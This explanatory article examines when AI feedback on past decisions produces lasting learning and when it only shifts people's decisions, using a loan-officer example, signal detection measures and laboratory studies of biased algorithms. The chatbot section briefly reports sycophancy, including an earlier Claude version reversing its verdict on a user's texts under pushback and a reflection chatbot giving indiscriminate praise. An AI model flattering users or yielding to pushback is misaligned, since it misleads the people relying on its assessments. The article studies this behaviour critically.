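# When AI feedback on people's decisions improves their later decisions, and when it only shifts them

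## What decision feedback is, and why a changed decision proves little

Decision feedback is information that people receive, after making a decision, about how good it was. Teachers and managers have long given it, and software now produces a lot of it. For example, a chess program marks a move as a blunder, or a chatbot tells someone that the message they sent to their sister was too harsh. People who get such comments often decide differently the next time. Some of them now decide better, but others have picked up the software's mistake or simply gone along with its comment.

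Suppose an AI system reviews the loans a bank's loan officer approved last quarter and tells her, "You approve too many risky loans." The next quarter she approves fewer.

The assessment is the verdict in the feedback, here "too many risky loans". It is accurate if it agrees with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer about the decision, established independently of both the AI and the officer. In her case, the ground truth could come from comparing the repayment records of several hundred of her loans with the losses the bank is willing to bear. Suppose the bank accepts four defaults in every hundred loans. The assessment is accurate if seven in a hundred of her loans default and false if only three do. The AI's risk scores cannot show whether the assessment is accurate, because the assessment came from them. The officer's feeling that the criticism was fair cannot show this either.

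### Feedback, advice and outcomes

The psychologists Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions*, define a feedback intervention as "providing people with some information regarding their task performance". The general definition in CEBMa's *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the research literature on the effect of feedback* (2019) adds that people use the information as a basis for improvement. The first, broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether anyone improves, which is the question to be answered.

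Advice concerns a decision that is still open. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues describe it as future-focused communication that aims to guide what the decision-maker does. For example, an AI gives a loan officer advice when it recommends declining an application she hasn't decided on yet. If she follows the recommendation, even without understanding it, her decision will be exactly as good as the recommendation. Decision feedback comes after the loan has been made, so it can only help by affecting how she decides later applications.

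In practice, feedback on past decisions overlaps with advice about future ones. "You approve too many risky loans" judges what a loan officer has done, but she will also read it as advice to approve fewer. It doesn't identify which ones to turn down. *Eliciting Advice Instead of Feedback Improves Developmental Input* argues that feedback between colleagues often fails for this reason, because it focuses too little on the future to give people anything concrete to act on. The officer can follow the message perfectly by approving fewer loans, yet know no more about risk than she did before.

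An outcome, by contrast, is what happened after the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid. A sound loan can fail because the borrower fell ill, and a reckless one can still be repaid. Outcomes also arrive months or years late, and the officer has to work out for herself what, if anything, they show about her judgement. Decision feedback is attractive because it spares her that work, but this also makes it risky, because when the AI has misread the record, she receives a finished interpretation that is wrong.

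Seeing outcomes would let her catch the error, but most studies of people working with AI haven't shown them to participants. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decision making, only six of which gave participants outcome feedback. In the rest, participants might see what the AI chose without learning whether they or the AI had been right.

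Some feedback contains more than a verdict. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, divide what psychologists call cognitive feedback into three parts. For a loan officer, the first would be information about the task, such as which features of an application tend to go with default. The second would be information about her own judgement, which might be that she gives great weight to salary and hardly any to existing debts. The third would be how well her judgements match the way loans turn out. An officer who knew all this could use it to judge an application she had never seen. The message she received was a crude version of the third part, without the other two.

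### Six explanations for one change

Say that the officer used to approve 80 applications in every hundred and now approves 70. At least six stories fit.

She may have become better at judging risk. The message prompted her to review her old files, and she noticed that most of the failed loans had gone to people with large existing debts. She now checks for such debts, and most of the ten extra applicants she declines would have defaulted.

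She may have learned a false rule. Many of the loans the AI marked as risky happened to be to self-employed applicants, so she concluded that the self-employed are bad risks. In this bank's records, they repay as reliably as anyone else. She declines ten more applicants in a hundred, as before, but she chooses the wrong people to decline.

Or she is complying, and her view of the applicants hasn't changed. She thinks the feedback is meant to make her approve fewer loans, so she turns down a few borderline cases. If she had been told that she approved too few, she would have approved a few borderline cases instead.

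Fear of being checked works slightly differently, because the verdict hardly matters. The officer now knows that something is reviewing her approvals, and declining is safer for her because a loan she declines can't default and embarrass her. A notice that reviews had begun, with no verdict, might have had the same effect.

Practice is one of the hardest explanations to rule out. The officer has another quarter's experience and might have become stricter anyway. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes this point central to its framework for describing what people carry away from using AI. People also change without AI, through practice, fatigue, forgetting and other experiences, so comparing their decisions before and after cannot isolate what the AI did. The useful comparison is with how she would have changed without the message.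 Nobody can observe that, but a bank can approximate it by looking at similar officers who received no message. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the system sends its message only after an unusually bad quarter, since a more ordinary quarter would probably have followed anyway.

Finally, she may already have wanted to improve. Perhaps she chose to turn on the review tool because she was worried about her losses, and had begun to read applications more carefully before the first message appeared. Her worry would then explain both why she received feedback and why her decisions changed. Researchers call this distortion self-selection, and it affects any record of people who chose to use such a tool.

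More than one of these can be true of the same officer in the same quarter, and we can't tell which from the approval rate. Even if the message contributed to the change, a fall from 80 to 70 might mean that she tells good loans from bad more reliably (her sensitivity has risen) or only that she demands more evidence before approving anyone (her criterion has shifted).

An unchanged approval rate is no more informative. If she still approved 80 in a hundred after the message, she might have chosen a different and better 80.

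### Whether it is true, and whether it lasts

Whether the change brings the officer's decisions closer to the ground truth is a separate question from whether it lasts and carries over to new cases once the AI is gone. A good teacher usually achieves both, which may be why people so often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

A long-standing distinction in educational psychology helps with the second question. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) separates learning, which researchers measure by long-term retention or transfer, from performance, which they measure during training. Retention is improvement that lasts after a delay, and transfer is improvement on cases the feedback did not cover. Performance during training is often a poor guide to either. It can improve without lasting learning, and the paper also recounts early research on animals and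 motor skills showing that learning can take place with no visible change in performance. A fair check on the loan officer would come some months later, with the review system switched off, and would include a type of loan the AI had never commented on.

Taken together, the two questions allow four results.

| | The change lasts and reaches new cases without the AI | The change disappears with the AI |
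|---|---|---|
| Decisions move closer to the truth | Learning | Help that lasts only while the AI is present |
| Decisions move no closer, or further away | Acquired error | Passing suggestion |

The officer has learned if she can still spot overindebted applicants after the bank cancels its AI subscription, and can do so for mortgages as well as car loans. If she still turns away self-employed applicants, she has an acquired error, which is a mistake someone picks up from an AI and keeps making without it.

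In the right-hand column, she may decide well for as long as the messages keep coming and then drift back to her old habits. That may still be useful to a bank that intends to keep the system running, and her return to the old standard does not show that the AI has damaged her judgement. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that someone who does worse after losing a useful tool may be no less able than before. The last possibility is that she declines some good applicants for a few weeks because of a mistaken remark, then forgets about it.

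These terms describe results in the person, and two more describe the feedback that produces them. A learning signal is feedback whose content makes later unaided decisions better, on new cases as well as old ones. If a message merely startled the officer into reading files more slowly, her decisions might improve permanently, but the message would not be a learning signal, because any startling message would have had the same effect and she would have learned nothing about risk from this one. A suggestion is feedback that moves later decisions towards the assessment whether or not the assessment is accurate.

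A suggestion can raise accuracy even if the person learns nothing from it. If the AI is right nine times in ten, an officer who follows all its advice will usually move in the right direction, and her results may look like those of someone who has understood. The difference would appear when the AI is wrong. So better decisions do not by themselves show that the feedback was a learning signal, especially when the AI is good.

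A lasting change does not show improvement either. People can remember a falsehood for years, apply it to new cases with confidence and teach it to their juniors. The officer's false rule about the self-employed would pass any test that measured only whether the effect of the feedback had lasted and spread. The rule may even be harder to shake off than a true belief. If she wrongly approves someone, the default eventually appears in the bank's records, but the bank never finds out whether an applicant she declined would have repaid the loan, so each self-employed person she turns away is a lost chance to discover that the rule is false.

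An officer may also belong in two cells of the table at once. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that the same history of working with an AI can leave a person better at some cases and systematically wrong about others. She might learn from the same AI messages both to look at existing debts and to distrust the self-employed. Her overall accuracy could then rise, fall or stay the same, depending mostly on how many self-employed people applied.

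### Comments on choices at the scale of chatbots

Far more people have a chatbot that will comment on what they did than have software that audits their lending. OpenAI's products alone reach more than one billion people a week (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a large sample of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Most of these conversations involve advice, but some include verdicts on past choices. One person asked whether the texts they had sent were anxious and clingy, and an earlier version of Claude changed its answer back and forth when the person objected, even though the objections did not change what the texts were like.

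Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. Using an automatic grader, Anthropic found it in 9% of the guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships.

Praise can be uninformative without being sycophantic in that sense. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied a chatbot meant to help people reflect. It praised them after roughly half of their turns, with little difference between turns in which they explored options, revised a plan or typed a few words. Someone who would have received the same praise for a different choice learns nothing from it about the choice they made, though it may well encourage them to stick with that choice. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of conversational AI, in that the response often depends too little on what the user's behaviour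 means for the other people involved.

None of this establishes how many users end up making better or worse decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Even if Claude did, both questions about the loan officer would remain unanswered.

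## What learning and suggestion each predict

An officer who has learned to judge risk and one who has only followed the AI's remark may both turn down more bad loans, but they treat good loans differently. The bank never learns how declined loans would have turned out, so it has to test this with old loans whose outcomes it knows. Suppose it picks 100 that ended in default and 100 that the borrowers repaid, hides the outcomes, and asks the officer to decide each application as if it were new. She takes one such test before the AI's message and another some months later, with different loans and no AI.

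### Telling loans apart and leaning towards an answer

Signal detection theory is a model of decisions under uncertainty that psychologists first applied to the senses, such as whether someone has noticed a faint tone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe its simplest form. The model treats the evidence a person has about each case as a single number. For the loan officer, the number is how risky an application looks to her. Bad loans look riskier on average, but some good loans look riskier than some bad ones, so on a graph the two groups form overlapping bell curves, with the bad loans further along the scale. The officer picks a cut-off on this scale and rejects every application above it.

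Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) point out in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that people can largely choose their criterion. The officer could be stricter tomorrow just by deciding to be, but to increase her sensitivity she would need better information or a better way of using what she has.

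Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two rates are enough to work out d′ and c. The hit rate is the share of bad loans she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good loans she rejects. A function called z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(84%) is about 1, while z(31%) and z(16%) are about −0.5 and −1. If she rejects 69% of the bad loans, her cut-off lies half a standard deviation below the bad loans' peak. If she rejects 31% of the good loans, it lies half a standard deviation above the good loans' peak. The peaks must then be about one standard deviation apart, with her cut-off halfway between them. In general, if both curves are equally wide,

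d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A c of zero means she has no bias toward approving or rejecting applications. A negative c means she needs less evidence to reject an application than to approve one.

Small tests need an adjustment, because an officer who rejects every bad loan has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses these formulas to score how well people check AI-assisted work, adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total before dividing.

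The table gives the officer's results before the message and two possible results afterwards.

| | Bad loans rejected | Good loans rejected | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 | 69% |
| After learning | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 | 84% |
| After mere suggestion | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |

In both cases she rejects 15 more of the 100 bad loans. If she has learned, she also rejects 15 fewer good ones, so she still rejects 100 of the 200 applications and her approval rate stays the same. If she has only followed the suggestion, she rejects 134, including 19 more good loans than before. In that case she is no better at telling good loans from bad, and slightly fewer of her decisions are right.

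The suggestion would look like a success in the bank's ordinary records. Before the message, she approves 100 loans, of which 31 are bad. Afterwards she approves 66, of which 16 are bad, so the default rate on her loans falls from 31% to 24%. That rate doesn't count the good customers she turned down. The same problem arises with tennis and baseball umpires whose calls a machine checks, since an umpire can make fewer mistakes of one kind simply by making more of the other.

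People shift their criterion in response to false feedback. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, showed people 40 pictures and the next day tested whether they could recognise them among new ones. During this test, one group received a mixture of true and false corrections, and was then told they were unusually prone to "recognising" pictures they had never seen. Another group was told they were unusually prone to missing pictures they had seen. Neither summary was based on how the person had done. A third group received no feedback.

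All 622 participants then took a second test with different pictures. A higher c means that someone demands more evidence before calling a picture familiar. The average c was 0.40 in the group accused of false recognition, −0.15 in the group accused of forgetting and 0.16 in the group without feedback. Both accused groups had shifted away from the error they were accused of, just as a loan officer told "too many risky loans" becomes more inclined to refuse. Yet the groups differed little in how much they said they distrusted their memory. People may have changed their strategy without changing their opinion of themselves, especially since the best scorers could win a bonus.

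Unearned praise can have a similar effect. In *Striatal prediction errors support dynamic control of declarative memory decisions*, a brain-imaging study, people saw "Correct!" about 70% of the time when they wrongly called a new item old. They became more willing to call items old as the test went on. According to the same paper, truthful feedback does not usually shift the criterion in such tests.

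Feedback can raise sensitivity too. *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults* tested people's judgements of whether things were within their reach. Among the ten who received feedback, false alarms fell while hits stayed about the same, so d′ rose. Their criterion also moved towards neutral, from −0.42 to −0.09, but this was only a trend. A comparison group showed no such changes. With groups this small, the result is more useful as an example of improvement than as evidence of how often feedback produces it.

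Researchers can disagree for years about which of the two has changed. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a dispute over "inoculation", training meant to help people recognise false news. Two analyses found that it made people more sceptical of all news without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. Supporters of the training then combined data from 33 of their own experiments and concluded that it does help people tell the two kinds of story apart. Counting only the false stories people caught could not have settled the dispute, because greater suspicion of everything would also have raised the count.

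### When a shift in criterion is a correction

So far half of the loans have been bad. Suppose instead that the officer works on a desk where 70% of applications are bad, perhaps because other lenders have already turned most of these people down. The share of correct decisions is then

0.7 × (bad loans rejected) + 0.3 × (good loans approved)

Before the message, the officer's accuracy is 69%, as it was with equal numbers of good and bad loans. After she shifts to rejecting 84% of bad loans and 50% of good ones, it is about 74%. She makes fewer mistakes, although she is no better at telling good applications from bad ones. With her sensitivity, this shift raises accuracy whenever more than about 56% of applications are bad. If only 30% were bad, it would cut accuracy from 69% to about 60%.

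Maniscalco and colleagues give a formula for the criterion that yields the most correct decisions. In the officer's case it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of good to bad applications, divided by d′. With 30 good applications for every 70 bad ones and a d′ of 0.99, the best c is about −0.86. At zero she was much too ready to approve, so "You approve too many risky loans" accurately described her leaning. Her move to −0.50 took her more than halfway to the best criterion. Had good and bad applications been equally common, her original criterion would have been the best one and the feedback would have been false.

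In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models that had to decide whether an action was warranted. When they changed some models' criteria without significantly changing their sensitivity, accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

Counting correct decisions also treats every mistake as equally costly, which a bank wouldn't do. With equal numbers of good and bad loans, the officer's shift avoids 15 bad loans but also refuses 19 good ones. The shift would still save the bank money if a bad loan cost it more than about 1.3 times what it loses by refusing a good one. As Maniscalco and colleagues stress, a criterion can only be best for a particular goal. There is therefore no ground truth about whether the officer is too lenient until whoever judges her has settled what the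 bank is trying to achieve.

So a shift in criterion doesn't prove that the message worked only by suggestion. If the officer really was too lenient, and she stays stricter on new applications without the AI, the message was a learning signal. She learned that she had been too lenient, though she may have learned nothing new about borrowers. But her results after a true message can't rule out that a false one would have made her just as strict.

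### Comparing accurate and inaccurate assessments

The direct way to find out is to give some people accurate assessments and others inaccurate ones, and to compare how far each group moves:

movement towards accurate assessments − movement towards inaccurate assessments

Suppose a bank has many loan officers, all of them too lenient. The bank randomly tells some that they are too lenient, some that they are too strict, and the rest nothing. Compared with the officers told nothing, the first group rejects 12 more applications per hundred and the second rejects 5 fewer. Officers therefore move 12 points towards the true assessment and 5 points towards the false one, a difference of 7. If both groups had moved 12 points, the difference would be zero, meaning that officers followed the assessment equally far whether or not it was true.

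The officers who hear nothing are needed because people also improve unprompted, and people can appear to respond to AI advice they never saw. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. One analysis took cases in which a first person disagreed with the AI and added a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was right and in 53% when it was wrong, an 18-point gap that the AI's advice could not have caused. A lenient officer who improves through practice alone would likewise seem to follow a true message and resist a false one.

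Berger and colleagues also studied people who saw the advice after giving their own answer. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 20% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Signal detection theory applies here too, with good advice as the signal and following advice as the response. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they leaned strongly towards keeping their own answer.

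Studies need to report the two movements separately as well as the difference between them, because the difference is zero both for someone who follows every assessment and for someone who ignores them all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses one measure for how people respond when the AI could correct their mistake, and another for how they respond when it could lead them away from a right answer.

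A large difference between people's responses to true and false messages doesn't prove that anyone has learned to judge loans either. An officer might check her files, ignore a message she sees is false, and follow a true one by refusing borderline applicants. She would be responding to the truth of the message without getting any better at telling good loans from bad ones. The comparison shows whether a message's accuracy affects how far people move, but not whether they have become better at the task, which can be measured by d′ on new, unaided cases.

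Together, these measures separate several of the explanations for the officer's stricter decisions. If she is complying, her decisions should shift in the direction of the verdict, whichever way it points, and her d′ should not change. If she is afraid of being checked, she should become stricter after either verdict. If she has adopted the false rule about self-employed applicants, her d′ should fall, at least in a test that includes many of them.

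### Why a rational person also follows errors

An officer can move equally towards true and false assessments without being gullible. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 40% chance that she is too lenient, and knows that the AI judges officers correctly 80% of the time, whether they are lenient or not. It tells her that she is too lenient. Out of 100 officers in her position, 40 are too lenient, and the AI correctly tells 32 of them so. The other 60 are not, and it wrongly tells 12 of them that they are. Since 32 of the 44 officers who receive this message are too lenient, she should raise her estimate to about 73%, whether or not the AI is right about her.

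This calculation is the same whether or not the AI is right about her. If she cannot check the verdict, she cannot tell a true one from a false one, and a perfectly rational officer will move equally far towards either. The feedback she receives is still a suggestion, but calling it that describes its effect and does not imply that she reasoned badly.

Researchers disagree about when the officer's reliance on the AI is appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts the definition that people rely on an AI appropriately if they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, the officer fails every time she accepts an error. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this judges people by outcomes they could not have known. It proposes judging their strategy instead, so that following an adviser is appropriate when the adviser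 can be expected to do better than the person would alone.

One of the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed shows how much the two standards can differ. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely above chance. Someone who always followed the AI would have repeated all its errors and still done far better than someone who never followed it.

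The second standard is fairer for judging a person, since it doesn't require the impossible. The feedback should still be judged by whether decisions improved, because an officer's good reason to trust the AI doesn't help an applicant she wrongly declines. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to separate these two judgments. It compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and attributes part of their shortfall to following the AI too often or too rarely and the rest to failing to distinguish when they should follow it from when they shouldn't.

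People who trust an AI reasonably, unlike those who comply blindly, should move further when the source is more reliable. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the officer's estimate should rise from 40% to about 93%. If it were right only half the time, her estimate should stay at 40%. If she moves just as far when she knows the verdict came from a coin toss, she is not weighing evidence. Sham feedback, which looks real but has nothing to do with the decision, is a weaker test if people believe it is genuine, because they may be trusting it for good reasons. Researchers have applied the same Bayesian reasoning to sycophantic chatbots, whose verdicts depend partly on what the user wants to hear.

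### Advice of unknown reliability

People seldom know how often an AI is right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people use an AI's advice without knowing this. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's answers.) The researchers showed 377 people in the United States photographs of 160 faces, one at a time. Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. Either estimate could determine a bonus, so they had reason to take both seriously. About half of the participants knew nothing about the AI. The others knew that it was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over 21 and for people under 21.

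The advice raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%, counting an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. The AI's own accuracy was 76.3%, higher than that of 91% of participants even after they had seen its answers. Most participants could have gained by following it more often, but people left their estimates unchanged in 78.6% of cases.

People who changed their estimates did so mostly because the AI had contradicted them. Those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI disagreed. Those who disagreed with the AI but were within ten points of 50% moved by about 8 points.

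Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the AI's errors were independent of the person's own, then under the AI's actual error rates someone who starts at 2.5% should rise only to about 7%, and someone who starts at 45% to about 69%. By this standard, participants moved much too far from confident estimates and not nearly far enough from uncertain ones.

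This isn't necessarily a mistake. The AI and the participants saw the same photographs, so a face that misled one may well have misled the other, and the AI's overall error rates don't measure how much its opinion adds to a person's own. Kovach and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, there is no single correct Bayesian answer for participants who knew nothing about the AI. People who reported near-certainty and then changed their answer by 30 points had probably been less certain than they said.

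A much simpler rule fitted the average estimates better. People leave their estimate alone if it is already on the AI's side of 50%, and otherwise move it a little more than halfway towards 50%. Under this rule, they try to reconcile the AI's verdict with what they already think, and hardly treat it as evidence of a particular strength. But for over a third of individuals, a version of Bayes' rule that allows for biases fitted better than a more flexible form of the simple rule.

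Participants responded in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. For example, when its verdict was "over 21", its agreement stopped affecting people once their own estimate was above 62%, whether or not the verdict was correct. Accuracy could still rise because most of the verdicts were correct.

Giving people figures for the AI's reliability also made almost no difference to their final accuracy, which was 66.3% with the figures and 66.1% without them. The figures barely changed how accurate people thought the AI was. When asked afterwards how often it had been right, the informed group said 68% on average and the uninformed group said 67%. Across the whole sample, people who thought the AI was more accurate gave its verdicts more weight, so the results are still consistent with the idea that people weigh a source by its reliability.

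The AI in this experiment gave advice while participants could still change their decision, but the design also allows a small check on learning. Participants first estimated the age of each new face unaided, having already seen the AI's opinions of the earlier faces. These first estimates showed no clear improvement over the 160 faces. Participants never learned anyone's true age, so they could not tell which of the AI's opinions were worth learning from.

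## Laboratory experiments that control how accurate the feedback is

In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, people saw an AI's opinion of 160 faces but got no better at judging faces for themselves. Glickman and Sharot found that people's own judgements can improve or worsen after a few dozen trials with an algorithm (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024). In their most tightly controlled experiment, they wrote the algorithms themselves, so they knew how wrong each one was and in which direction.

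### Estimating moving dots

In that experiment, 120 people watched 100 white dots move across a screen for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They did this 30 times alone, then 30 times with each of three algorithms, in varying order. The instructions called the algorithms A, B and C and described each as an AI trained to do the task.

The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overstated it by 0 to 49 points, and by 25 on average. The noisy one was off by about as much as the biased one, but its errors were random and didn't tend to be too high or too low.

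On each trial, people first gave their own estimate. Then, before seeing the algorithm's answer, they decided how much weight it should have in a joint answer. If someone answered 53, gave their own answer 40% of the weight, and the algorithm's answer was 73, the joint answer was 65. The algorithm's answer then appeared for two seconds. Because people saw it only after giving their own estimate, the algorithm could affect their estimates only through what they had picked up on earlier trials. Someone who had answered 45 and then saw 70 would gather that their estimate was too low, even though the feedback included no explicit judgment of it.

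Glickman and Sharot scored the estimates in two ways:

bias = average of (estimate − true percentage)

error = average of |estimate − true percentage|

The vertical bars mean that the size of each miss counts but not its direction. If the truth is 50 both times, someone who answers 40 and then 60 has an error of 10 and no bias, while someone who answers 60 both times has the same error and a bias of 10.

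| | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |

People's error fell by about a tenth with the accurate algorithm, and their estimates drifted to the right with the biased one. The noisy algorithm did not significantly change either their error or their rightward bias. It is a useful comparison because people working with it had just as much practice and also believed they were working with an AI. Their error was 0.88 points higher than with the accurate algorithm, which itself reduced error by 1.55 points compared with working alone. Some of that 1.55-point improvement may have come from practice, although people could also have learned a little from the noisy answers, which were right on average.

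The biased algorithm overshot by 25 points, but people drifted only about 2 points to the right. Their average error didn't get worse. If someone's errors follow a bell curve and average 15 points, a two-point drift adds only about a tenth of a point to that average, so a study that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the effect.

Both effects grew with exposure. In two follow-up experiments, each with 50 new people, participants worked with a single algorithm for five blocks of trials. Those with the biased algorithm had an average bias of 5.03 points, which grew by about a point per block. Those with the accurate algorithm reduced their error by 3.55 points on average, and this improvement grew by 0.84 points per block. Neither follow-up included people who practised alone for five blocks, so practice could explain part of the gain in accuracy, although it is a poor explanation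 for the steady increase in bias to the right.

### Equal influence, unequal awareness

The accurate algorithm improved people's accuracy about as much as the biased algorithm increased their bias. These changes aren't directly comparable, so Glickman and Sharot put both on a common scale. For each person, they calculated how many standard deviations separated the bias with the biased algorithm from that person's bias with the other algorithms. They did the same for accuracy with the accurate algorithm, and the averages were almost identical. They also divided each change by the person's starting score and again found no difference. This comparison is weaker because the average starting bias was close to zero, and dividing by numbers near zero gives erratic results.

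In the dots experiment, people learned something true from an accurate source and something false from an inaccurate one, with no sign that they resisted the false lesson more. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, since they never saw the true percentages.

At the end, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about a point higher than the biased one's. They rated the biased algorithm's influence no higher than the noisy one's, although only the biased algorithm had shifted their estimates in one direction.

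The ratings are good evidence that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, but the question was ambiguous. Someone who remembered giving algorithm B little weight in the joint answers might have truthfully reported little influence, without considering whether their own estimates had moved. A drift of two points would also have been hard to notice among errors of 15. If this is typical, asking people whether an AI has affected their judgement will mostly reveal how they consciously decided to use its answers.

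### Sad faces and swapped labels

In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the AI got its bias from people. Fifty participants looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and barely biased.

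The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When individual answers are hard to predict, always choosing the more common one is an easy way to be right more often. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network then answered "more sad" every time.

A new group of 50 people judged 150 sets of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the biased network's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the last.

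The researchers ran the experiment with three more groups to test whether the network's answers influenced people because of their content or because they came from an AI. One group saw answers from other people, one saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and one saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
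|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label had a large effect on how often people switched answers. They switched about a third of the time when they thought an AI disagreed with them, whether or not the source was an AI. Their later first answers depended more on what the source had actually shown them than on the label. Participants who mistook people's answers for an AI's switched almost as often as those with the real AI, but they took on less than half as much bias. The label also had some effect on bias, which grew over the blocks. Still, how often people defer to a system is evidently a poor guide to how much it changes their own judgement.

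Trusting the AI was also reasonable in this task. The network gave the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people who had supplied its training data. Someone who copied the network would have been right slightly more often than those people, but also much more inclined to see sadness.

Another experiment gave people no feedback, but it did test them without the AI. A hundred people repeatedly chose which of six strangers was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men, while the others looked at abstract patterns. When everyone repeated the first task, the share of choices that went to White men rose from 32% to 38% in the group that saw the AI pictures and fell from 28% to 27% in the other group. The effect therefore continued after people stopped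 looking at the pictures, but only for minutes.

### Reversed feedback on fine visual judgements

Vision researchers gave people false feedback to study perceptual learning long before anyone used AI to give feedback. Perceptual learning is the improvement, with practice, in seeing or hearing fine differences. A common test is the vernier task, where people judge whether one of two lines placed end to end is slightly to the left or right of the other.

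*A study about selective attention and learning in the human visual system* (Shibata, 2008) describes an experiment in which Herzog and Fahle manipulated the feedback in this task. They first gave people truthful feedback after every answer, then reversed some of it, so that correct answers counted as wrong. Accuracy fell, but it recovered within about a dozen trials once the feedback was truthful again. Herzog and Fahle thought this was much too fast for a change in the visual system itself. They concluded that people still saw the lines as well as before (their sensitivity, in signal detection theory) and had only changed how they decided what to answer (their criterion).

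The false feedback worked partly because most of the feedback was true. *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, which adapts Herzog and Fahle's design, explains that trials with large, obvious offsets and truthful feedback kept people from noticing the reversed feedback on harder trials. An AI system that is right about easy cases and wrong about hard ones would give its users a similar mixture of feedback, and they would find it reliable whenever they could check it.

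According to *Dissecting the Roles of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments*, reversed feedback on especially difficult vernier trials also biased people's answers on easier trials, where the feedback was truthful. Yet the effect could be specific to location. When researchers gave opposite false feedback for lines in different parts of the visual field, people developed opposite biases in the two places.

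Whether such effects last seems to depend on whether the feedback changed people's criterion or their sensitivity. Aberg and Herzog (2012), in *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently*, found that changes in criterion did not outlast the training session, while changes in sensitivity carried over to the next day. A score after each block of trials affected sensitivity but not the criterion. Biased feedback after every trial could also change sensitivity, so much that people might see a line offset to the left as offset to the right.

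This last finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that false feedback changes only people's decisions, not what they see. It also leaves open how long the bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiments would last. People may have answered "more sad" more often because they had become readier to give that answer, or because the faces had come to look sadder to them. The vernier results suggest that the bias might disappear overnight in the first case, but it could last much longer in the second.

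Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily improve sensitivity either. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments on a perceptual task with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. The feedback reduced their bias towards one answer but didn't make them any better at telling the stimuli apart.

### How false feedback can improve performance

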